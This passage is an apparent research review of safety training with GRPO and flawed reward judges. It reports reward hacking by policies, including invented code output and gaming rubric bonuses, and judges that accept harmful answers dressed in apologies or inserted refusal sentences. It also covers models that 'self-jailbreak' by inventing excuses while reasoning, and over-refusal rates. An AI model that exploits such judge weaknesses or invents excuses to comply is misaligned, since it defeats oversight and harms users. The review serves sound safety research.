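When the trigger was "python", the models wrote a program and made up its output. Qwen then solved 4.0 per cent of problems in 16 attempts, down from 86.2 per cent before training. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the same word raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores, because that model's answers were more often right when they included code. The damage from a trigger therefore depends on the behaviour that comes with it.

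### Advantage and starting frequency

Egashira and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take all the answers $S_t$ that contain a trigger $t$ and average the advantages $A^*$ that a perfect checker would have given them:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

The value is positive when answers with the trigger are better than their groups' average and negative when they are worse. The researchers then trained a separate model on each of about 60 three-word triggers, which appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of answers before training. Four of these triggers illustrate the pattern.

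| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Answers containing it at the start | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Triggers that appeared with good answers spread along with them, even if the triggers were rare at first, and training plateaued. Triggers that appeared with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but if they were rare, they tended to disappear as the policy learned to solve the problems.

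Gupta and Joshi summarise the rule as conditional advantage times initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't predict the size of the damage. It is about −0.008 for "let me verify" and −0.017 for "reason step by", a twofold difference, yet one trigger was harmless and the other caused a complete collapse. The two positive triggers have products further from zero than "let me verify" and did moderate damage. These results are better described as a race between the trigger and correct answers.

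J, the measure that worked for random errors, would have ranked these checkers wrongly. The checker that accepts "reason step by" initially accepts about 13 per cent of wrong answers, so its J is about 0.87. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of 0.5 but did little harm. Egashira and colleagues found a similar reversal when they limited the near misses a checker accepted to those on one side of the right value. This lowered the initial error rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

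A policy may not learn to exploit a trigger that works only some of the time. When "python" earned a false accept 80 per cent of the time, Qwen's accuracy at first declined, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 per cent, the policy didn't exploit the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason under Egashira and colleagues' definition, which uses a perfect checker's rewards. Those rewards don't depend on how often the faulty checker errs.

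Comparing expected rewards gives a better explanation. Suppose answers with the trigger are right with probability $c_t$, other answers are right with probability $c_0$, and the checker accepts a wrong answer containing the trigger with probability $f$. Using the trigger pays if

$$c_t+(1-c_t)f>c_0$$

Answers with made-up program output are almost never right, so this is roughly $f>c_0$. A trigger that always works earns more reward on average than ordinary answers as long as the policy makes any mistakes, while one that works half the time does so only while ordinary answers are right less than half the time. The models began with an accuracy of about 20 per cent, so even the weaker trigger had an advantage at first, but ordinary answers apparently improved before it could spread.

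False rejects that followed a pattern did much less harm, because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A policy can't avoid false rejects this way if the checker rejects everything on one topic.

### How wording changes a safety judge's verdict

Safety judges' errors follow a pattern. *Know Thy Judge* tested four open judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful, and on versions that a language model had rewritten in three ordinary styles. A human annotator who did not see the original labels gave the same label to 99 to 100 per cent of the rewritten responses. The table shows the style that caused the largest rise in missed harm.

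| Judge | Harmful responses accepted | Harmless responses rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 0.40 → 0.26 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 0.84 → 0.80 |

The sample had only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's rise amounts to five responses and the largest rise, the HarmBench classifier's, to 12. The HarmBench result is still large enough to matter. Rewriting raised the classifier's acceptance rate by 24 points for harmful responses and 8 points for harmless ones, so training a policy on its verdicts would reward the style in every answer.

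Apologetic wording has an even larger effect on some judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges, using 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other subjects. One test paired each response with a copy that differed only by an added apology. A reliable judge should call this a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 98 percentage points. Most of the other judges also preferred the apologetic copy, but Command R Plus was nearly neutral and Command R preferred the version without the apology.

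The effect was much smaller when the two responses came from different models. In that case, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most about 15 points. Judges therefore relied on the apology mainly when the responses were otherwise similar. This may matter for GRPO late in training, when the answers in a group are often nearly alike. The parallel is imperfect because these judges chose between two responses, while a GRPO judge usually scores each answer separately.

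Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced a related error to guard models' training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on it can learn that refusal wording means safety, whatever else the response contains. The researchers tested nine guards by inserting refusal sentences into harmful responses without changing the harmful content. A guard failed if any of three such sentences changed its verdict from harmful to harmless. The researchers used three unrelated sentences as a control.

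| Guard | Training data | Failures with refusal wording | Failures with control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

*Share of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's own test set*

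GR-Train has almost the same imbalance as WildGuardMix, with only 114 of its 19,750 refusals labelled harmful. Aegis2 includes a wider variety of safe responses, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help. Guards trained on Aegis2 data did barely worse with refusal wording than with control sentences. This fits Feng and colleagues' explanation, although the guards also differ in other ways.

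The weakness can be at least partly repaired. Switching off a small share of each guard's internal components reduced the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered responses. The researchers did not train a policy against the repaired guards, so it's unclear whether the policy would find other errors.

### Judges under attack

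*A Coin Flip for Safety* studied judges on responses obtained by attacking a model, which differ from the responses in most validation sets. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models, either directly or with one of four attacks. Human annotators then rated the responses for harm. The paper gives the number of responses as both 6,442 and 6,642, but the larger figure matches the sum of its two rounds of labelling.

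The judges' near-chance average comes from a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on unattacked requests ranged from 45 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B's responses to 58 per cent for those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful did not solve the problem.

These figures cover only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, a restriction the researchers used to save labelling effort. They therefore don't measure judges' accuracy on ordinary responses. Human annotators considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22 per cent, harmful. The sample contains many harmless responses that look harmful to a judge and none of the harmful ones that StrongREJECT missed, so it is better evidence of false rejects than of false accepts.

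The judges' errors in the study clustered. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the request, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51 to 59 per cent were right only 17 to 30 per cent of the time when all the others were wrong. A shared tendency to call responses harmful could cause part of that drop, even if each judge's errors were otherwise random. It less easily explains why near-unanimous mistakes were concentrated on particular requests.

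A panel of judges won't reliably correct errors that its members share. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got somewhat better results from a jury of three judges, chosen partly because they had opposing biases, but apologies still affected the jury's judgments.

### Why random flips are a poor guide

Plesner and colleagues' Qwen3 8B kept about 80 per cent of its gain with a J of 0.2, and all four judges in *Know Thy Judge* had a higher J than that, even on the rewritten responses. This doesn't show that any of them is good enough for training, because random flips keep the error rate fixed, while a judge that is lenient towards one style makes more errors as the policy adopts that style.

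WildGuard's results suggest how strong the incentive to add refusal wording could be. On its own test set, it missed about 33 per cent of harmful responses without any added wording. Adding refusal wording changed its verdict on up to another 38 per cent, so it would accept up to about 70 per cent in total. In a group of eight answers, a harmful answer with such wording would on average earn about twice the reward of one without it.

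A genuine refusal would usually get an even higher reward, since every refusal in WildGuard's training data is labelled harmless. If the policy often refuses, GRPO should therefore favour genuine refusals over harmful answers that sound like them. The risk is greater with disguised requests, which a policy may almost never refuse outright. A group of answers to such a request may contain no genuine refusal, and the answer with the highest reward could then be a harmful one with cautious wording.

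By Egashira and colleagues' rule, refusal wording should lead to a plateau more often than a collapse, because it is common in chat models from the start and nearly always accompanies safe answers. A policy that learned to use it everywhere would probably become safer at first. After that, the judge would reward real refusals and the harmful answers it wrongly accepts equally, so the remaining harm would no longer produce a useful training signal. The measured attack success rate could keep falling if the same judge did the measuring.

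This is an inference from two kinds of experiment. The four studies of safety judges found patterned errors, but none trained a policy on the judges' scores. Egashira and colleagues did train policies, but on arithmetic and with errors they had built in. Together, the experiments show that results from random flips can't establish that a safety judge is good enough. They don't show how often GRPO would exploit a real judge.

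### Errors that the policy never finds

A patterned error does little harm if the policy triggers it too rarely to learn from it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so a checker whose errors were triggered by that word worked as well as a perfect one. Errors triggered by answer length were also hard to exploit, unless the range of lengths was wide or close to the model's usual length. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case with a naturally occurring flaw, in which unit tests let some wrong programs pass. This inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but false accepts did not become more common over 800 steps and accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

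*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how long a policy takes to find a flaw. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one on following instructions and one on health. A language model scored each answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a format or self-praise. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus at the expense of quality.

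The policy exploited six of the eight combinations of feature and prompt set, starting at steps ranging from 68 to 478. It never exploited the other two, which Wang and colleagues put down to the rarity of those features in the answers. They also measured how closely each exploited feature went with good answers during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{good})\,/\,P(\text{no feature}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{poor})\,/\,P(\text{no feature}\mid\text{poor})}$$

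A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. The three features with ratios of 0.91 to 1.09 took off between steps 68 and 116, while the three with ratios of 0.53 to 0.86 took off between steps 301 and 478. Six runs is a small sample, but the result agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that training amplifies even a rare trigger if it accompanies correct answers.

These delays weaken the argument from undiscovered errors. A researcher who stopped every run at step 100 would have seen only two of the six failures. The later failures were no milder than the early ones. After training with the most damaging bonus on the health prompts, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus.

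Chance also affects whether a judge's flaws ruin training. Gupta and Joshi report that when one group trained a policy on mathematics with a real judge, five of ten seeds collapsed into worthless outputs that the judge accepted. The judge had the same flaws in all ten runs, so a single successful run would have been weak evidence that the flaws were harmless.

A safety judge's errors involving refusals and apologies are the most likely to surface, because both are common in a chat model's answers to harmful requests and strongly associated with safe answers. A judge's leniency toward an unusual style is a smaller concern, because the policy might never use that style enough to be rewarded for it.

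### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers. Most of the evidence on how well this accuracy predicts the judge's value as a reward comes from mathematics, science and medicine. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 human-labelled answers, half of them correct, to test judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it.

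That first result is hard to explain with random errors. When half the answers are right, accuracy and J have a simple relation:

$$J=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

An accuracy of 81 per cent gives a J of 0.62, and 92 per cent gives 0.84. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, a policy should improve at both accuracies, but more slowly at 81 per cent. The decline suggests either that the weaker judges made errors the policy could exploit, or that they were much less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark.

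A judge can also be much more accurate without helping the policy much. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained judge that classifies answers far more accurately than the rule-based checker Math-Verify. Using it as the reward raised a policy's score by only 0.8 points more than using Math-Verify did. Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats, and a policy can learn to avoid those formats, which may explain the small difference.

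Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had a judge score each criterion with either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. They used these scores to train two small Qwen models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, in groups of eight answers. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four training settings, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings separated answers that would otherwise have tied, so more groups had non-zero advantages.

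The differences were small, and a larger model from the judge's family graded the final answers, so some of the improvement might reflect preferences the two models share. Accuracy had some bearing on the results in this study too. Asking the judge to assess all the criteria at once usually made its verdicts less accurate, and it led to a worse policy in 10 of 16 comparisons.

With a safety judge, finer scores could also teach the policy the judge's taste in apologies, since only wording separates two equally safe refusals.

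Agreement with human annotators is not a sufficient test of a safety judge. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, larger judges agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they were not consistently less sensitive to irrelevant wording. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can score well by treating apologies as a sign of safety. To detect this, a developer would need to test the judge on answers in which wording and harm vary independently.

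Occasional access to a more reliable judge might limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker once every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the policy still learned to produce the trigger alongside correct answers. In safety training, human review or a much stronger judge would have to play the role of the perfect checker, and needing it for half of all steps would defeat much of the purpose of using a cheap judge.

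## Refusals that models can already produce before safety training

Several research groups have made models much safer with little or no use of a judge's verdicts on the models' answers. Their results suggest that many open models can already refuse harmful requests but often fail to do so. When GRPO starts from such a model, much of the safety gain could come from refusals the model could already produce before training.

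### Training a model on its own refusals

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained open reasoning models on refusals that the same models had written. They added an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. A frozen copy of the model responded, and they discarded any response that the guard model Llama-Guard-3 classified as unsafe. They then fine-tuned the model to give the remaining responses without the instruction. They also trained it on its ordinary answers to harmless prompts, to keep it useful.

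| Model | Average error before | Average error after | Steered refusals that the guard discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 29.7% | 4.84% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3% | 17.4% | 3.29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 5.1% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 4.5% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2% | 42.2% | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 2.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 0.48% |

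*Average error is the mean of the harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks and the over-refusal rate on a fourth, XSTest.*

The share of Qwen3-4B's HarmBench answers that were harmful fell from 38.21 to 9.63 per cent. The share of harmless XSTest requests it refused rose only from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent, so the model had not simply learned to refuse everything.

Llama-Guard-3 had little effect as a filter. It discarded about one in 600 of Qwen3-8B's steered refusals, and replacing it with WildGuard changed the average error of the four Qwen3 models by less than a point. Chen and colleagues also used Llama-Guard-3 to measure harmful answers, which could have made the results look better than they were. However, when they tested the trained Qwen3-8B with other evaluators, its average error was 5.3 per cent according to GPT-6 and 4.9 per cent according to human annotators.

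The instruction mattered much more than the guard. In a comparison without it, Lee and colleagues sampled five ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's average error then rose slightly, from 19.6 to 21.3 per cent. A prompt that the model answers safely with probability $p$ passes this filter with probability $p^5$, which is 77 per cent when $p$ is 95 per cent but only 0.03 per cent when $p$ is 20 per cent. The training set therefore consisted mostly of prompts that the model already answered safely.

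Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, using the guard's safety score and a format check as the reward. Its average error fell to 37.0 per cent after 21.3 hours, compared with 29.7 per cent after about three hours for ThinkSafe. Another method, which used no guard, trained the model to match the token probabilities that a frozen copy of itself produced when told to refuse, and reached 28.9 per cent. Qwen3-0.6B could therefore refuse more than it did after GRPO, although this comparison covers only one small model.

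ThinkSafe's instruction stated that the prompt was harmful, so these experiments mainly show that models can write a refusal when instructed to, but don't show that they could have identified the harmful prompts unaided.

### Refusals that disappear during reasoning

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found evidence that models can often recognise harmful requests. They compared open models before and after developers trained them to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The original models answered fewer than 5 per cent of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests harmfully. After the reasoning training, which was not meant to affect safety, the rate was between 60 and 95 per cent. The researchers set a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but applied it to both versions.

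In many of these failures, the reasoning contained an excuse that the user had not offered. One model, asked for a plan to steal shoppers' credit card details, suggested in its reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and then wrote the plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85 per cent of such cases, the reasoning described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the reasoning models whether each request was safe, the models classified 95 to 99 per cent of the requests as unsafe.

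That classification test included no harmless requests, so a model that labelled every request unsafe would have done just as well. Self-jailbreaking accounted for only 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers.

Further experiments on s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, support the view that the model could still refuse harmful requests. The researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to rating a request as harmful. Pushing the activations in that direction just after an excuse made refusals more common. The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with 50 safety examples added, and the resulting model refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests. Fifty examples can't cover every kind of harmful request, so they probably preserved a behaviour that the Qwen model already had. About 37 per cent of the new model's safe responses still included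 excuses in their reasoning, but the excuses no longer led to harmful answers.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found a similar effect within a single model, Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. On requests involving deception, its safety score was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. The gap was larger between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 0.35, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.91. That comparison is weaker evidence of a lost ability, because DeepSeek built its model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rather than the Instruct version.

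Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for the point at which the refusal disappears. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations $h$ whether it would refuse:

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The researchers trained the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on 256 examples, and the probe was more than 95 per cent accurate on new ones. They applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, the fixed text that closes the reasoning. In safer models, it fell little or not at all at those tokens.

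The probe may partly detect harmful topics, because its refusal examples were all responses to harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. A high score during the reasoning is therefore stronger evidence that the model detected the harm than that it was about to refuse.

Yin and colleagues' interventions provide more direct evidence. They looked for attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning. Switching off 3 per cent of the heads cut the attack success rate to below 10 per cent, without teaching the model any new refusals. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on only the 1.7 per cent of the safety data with the largest fall in the score, which worked about as well as fine-tuning on all of it.

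Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and scored the reasoning and the answers separately. The reasoning usually stayed safe, but when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Few rollouts therefore recovered from harmful reasoning, so GRPO would have had few examples of recovery to reinforce.

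### A reward that only checks for refusal

*AlphaAlign* shows how little information a safety reward can contain. Its training program knows in advance whether each prompt is harmful. It searches the final answer for known refusal phrases, such as "Sorry, I can't comply", and checks that the response has the required format. Write $V_r=1$ if the program finds a refusal and $V_f=1$ if the format is right, with both zero otherwise. The safety reward is

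$$R=\begin{cases} r_fV_f+r_aV_r & \text{if the prompt is harmful}\\ r_fV_f-r_aV_r & \text{if the prompt is harmless}\end{cases}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_a$ are fixed weights. On harmless prompts, a separate model adds a reward for answers that are more helpful than average. No judge assesses whether a response is safe, and no reward applies to the content of the reasoning. The paper reports substantial safety improvements in fewer than 200 training steps, which suggests that training mostly brought out an existing ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

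The prompt template also made correct responses more likely before the first update, because it included an instruction to assess the safety of the question before answering and supplied the words for a refusal. The reward therefore had correct responses to reinforce from the start.

### How often a group contains a safe answer

GRPO has no refusal instruction unless the developer adds one, so it depends on the policy producing a safe answer by chance. If each answer to a prompt is safe with probability $p$, all $G$ answers are safe with probability $p^G$ and all are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. Chen and colleagues use the remainder to find how often a group contains both:

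$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the results are as follows.

| Chance that an answer is safe | Groups with both kinds | Groups with only unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 2% | 15% | 85% |
| 10% | 57% | 43% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 98% | 15% | almost none |

With an accurate judge that returns only accept or reject, a group whose answers are all safe or all unsafe has advantages of zero. In groups of eight, a prompt that the model answers safely 2 per cent of the time therefore contributes to training in about one group out of seven. DeepSeekMath's groups of 64 would raise that to 73 per cent, but would require eight times as many samples per prompt.

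According to El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for training with a KL penalty, even a very rare refusal could become the usual response, but only if GRPO samples it often enough to reinforce it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a behaviour is too rare before preference training, the training is very unlikely to instil it without damaging the model's other abilities.

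### When the judge accepts one of eight unsafe answers

A judge's mistakes can create advantages in groups that should have none. If all eight answers are unsafe and the judge accepts one, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. GRPO then reinforces an unsafe answer as strongly as it would reinforce the only refusal in a group.

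These cases are common even with a fairly good judge. If the judge accepts 5 per cent of unsafe answers at random, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight unsafe answers is $1-0.95^8$, or about 34 per cent. For a prompt that the model answers safely 2 per cent of the time, about 29 groups in 100 would contain only unsafe answers and at least one false accept, while about 15 would contain a safe answer. If the judge also rejected 5 per cent of safe answers, about 72 per cent of the answers it rewarded would be harmful.

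Random errors still cancel on average, because the judge is equally likely to wrongly accept any of the unsafe answers in the group. With both error rates at 5 per cent, J is 0.9, so training moves towards refusal over enough groups. In a short run, however, the random updates may outweigh the few useful ones.

Judge errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. Suppose the judge always accepts harmful answers that open with a warning, and one in eight of the policy's answers is of this kind. In a group with one such answer and no refusal, that answer always gets an advantage of +2.65. About two thirds of groups would contain a harmful answer with a warning, but if 2 per cent of answers were refusals, only 15 per cent of groups would contain a refusal. Harmful answers with warnings could then spread before the policy had produced many refusals for GRPO to reinforce.

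### Plain GRPO on four reasoning models

In a preliminary experiment with harmful prompts and a binary safety reward, Chen and colleagues found that about half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. In a related run on Qwen3-8B, about 24 per cent of answers to harmful prompts were safe. If every prompt had the same 24 per cent chance of a safe answer, only about 11 per cent of groups would have been entirely unsafe, so the safe answers must have been concentrated on certain prompts.

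The researchers trained four models with plain GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and 4,500 steps.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.21 → 32.56 | 8.31 → 31.95 | 43.00 → 34.45 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.05 → 27.74 | 4.47 → 2.24 | 38.35 → 30.10 | 0.40 → 2.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 56.98 → 31.89 | 63.58 → 23.96 | 53.15 → 36.50 | 1.20 → 6.40 |
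| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.33 → 18.77 | 53.99 → 7.70 | 49.70 → 12.40 | 0.40 → 25.60 |

*Error rates in per cent before and after GRPO. The first three tests measure harmful answers.*

GRPO reduced harmful answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-4B on StrongREJECT, where harmful answers rose from 8.31 to 31.95 per cent, or from 26 to 100 of the 313 requests. The rise is hard to explain because the same model improved on the other two tests. It could be a real failure on one type of request or a misplaced decimal point, since 10 harmful answers would be 3.195 per cent. However, the paper's average for the model uses the higher figure. A repeat run would show which explanation is right.

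DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B had the lowest harmful-answer rates after GRPO on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but it also refused about a quarter of harmless requests. The same model trained with ThinkSafe gave more harmful answers on all three tests but refused only 1.6 per cent of harmless requests. Some of GRPO's apparent advantage on this model therefore came from refusing more requests in general.

On the two Qwen3 models, ThinkSafe reduced average errors to about 5 per cent, while GRPO left them at 24.9 and 15.5 per cent. These models could clearly already refuse, but GRPO brought out only a small part of that ability. A good explanation is that GRPO had too few safe answers to reinforce, and further experiments on Qwen3-8B support this. Three GRPO variants designed to prevent zero advantages had average errors of 16.1 to 16.5 per cent, no better than plain GRPO. A version that also trained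 directly on safe answers from ThinkSafe's data raised the share of safe rollouts from 24.3 to 49.7 per cent.

Chen and colleagues' full method, which adds direct training on safe answers and several safeguards against over-refusal, reached an average error of 1.9 per cent. The contribution of each part is less certain. For one intermediate version, the paper reports an average error of 2.36 per cent and an over-refusal rate of 14.4 per cent. With that over-refusal rate, the four-test average used elsewhere would be at least 3.6 per cent, so the paper must have calculated this figure differently or made an error.

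The settings may also have held plain GRPO back. Chen and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of 1, which is 25 times DeepSeekMath's value and keeps the policy much closer to its starting point. They gave the same weight to an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers. When a group has no useful advantages, these two terms are all that remains. The researchers proved that, if every answer within reach is unsafe, the terms then favour the distribution

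$$\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the two weights. Equal weights make $\alpha$ one half, so an unsafe answer that was nine times as common as another would become only three times as common. This helps explain why unsafe answers became more varied during training while remaining frequent. GRPO without an entropy bonus would not have this effect, so the four runs are better evidence about this configuration than about GRPO in general.

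### The same safety recipe at two model sizes

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained a separate safety model, first on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning, and later merged its behaviour into Beam. In early versions, Reflection increased the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or training recipe. The over-refusal rate fell by 48.7 per cent relative to the smaller model's rate, while the rate at which the model refused harmful requests or redirected the user fell by 3.1 per cent.

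The safety recipe produced quite different behaviour in each model. The larger model may have been better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones before safety training, but it may also have learned more from the same examples and rewards. Reflection's comparison can't distinguish these explanations. It also covers only two models, and the company used a preliminary version of its safety test.

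The reinforcement learning stage mostly made the safety model more cautious. In the final version, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent in relative terms, while answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5 per cent. The judge was supposed to penalise both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but the training data contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

Reflection also removed tasks the model already handled reliably after supervised training. With GRPO, this would avoid generating rollouts for prompts where every answer is safe and only the judge's errors can produce an update. It would not help with prompts where every answer is unsafe.

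### What makes training favour refusal

A model that can refuse a request can usually also comply with it, and training can make either behaviour more likely. The reasoning training that Yong and Bach studied made models that had previously refused almost everything on the test comply much more often. The reward therefore still has to favour refusal over compliance.

Selecting refusals may not require a sophisticated judge. ThinkSafe and AlphaAlign both relied on knowing which prompts were harmful, without needing a detailed assessment of each response. If a GRPO run uses only plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts, labeling each prompt and searching responses for refusal phrases might provide most of the same information as the judge.

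A judge is more useful when the right response is advice suited to the request, which a phrase search can't assess. It can also catch a response that begins with a refusal and then gives the harmful instructions. The experiments on existing refusals don't show that models already make these distinctions reliably.

The evidence also comes mainly from models that had earlier safety training or were distilled from other companies' systems. Lee and colleagues warn that their method may not work on base models without such training. The average error of one model they tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, fell only from 50.2 to 42.2 per cent, and the guard discarded nearly 13 per cent of the responses that model wrote when told to refuse. A model like that may need safe examples from another source before it produces many safe responses for GRPO to reinforce.

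## Safety training on Llama and Qwen with a judge's probability as the reward

Chat models with earlier safety training already refuse most harmful requests, so GRPO has many refusals to reinforce from the first step. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, published in November 2026, Lee and colleagues (not the ThinkSafe group) trained two such models on a real safety judge's scores. They also tracked the harmful answers the judge missed, which gives some evidence of what the judge contributed.

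### A judge that returns only probabilities

The judge was Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by TypeSafe's founder (Almeida, 2026), describes a model that answers questions with fixed options, attaches a probability to each answer, and cannot write text.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) compared Jev with human labels on StrongREJECT responses. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.809 for Jev and 0.811 for the benchmark's own scorer. Jev's probabilities were less reliable as absolute numbers, with a median calibration error of 0.168 across benchmarks. This matters less for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

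Lee and colleagues used Jev to estimate the probability $p$ that an answer contained harmful content. They defined Jev's confidence as the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and called a verdict confident if this was at least 0.93. That was the lowest threshold at which 95 per cent of the confident verdicts on 100 calibration examples were right. An answer with $p$ below 0.07 therefore counts as confidently safe.

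Before training, they tested Jev on 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful. It confidently rated 30 of them harmless, but never confidently flagged a harmless response as harmful. Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 of those 30, compared with about three if the two models' errors were independent.

### Six rewards for two policies

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or 76,800 rollouts. Harmful prompts made up 40 per cent of the training pool. The rest were harmless, and half of those were borderline requests that a cautious model might refuse.

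The training program knew which prompts were harmful and chose the reward accordingly.

| Condition | Reward on harmful prompts | Reward on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 minus Jev's probability of harm | 1 minus Jev's probability of refusal |
| Binary | 1 if Jev's probability of harm is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | Same |
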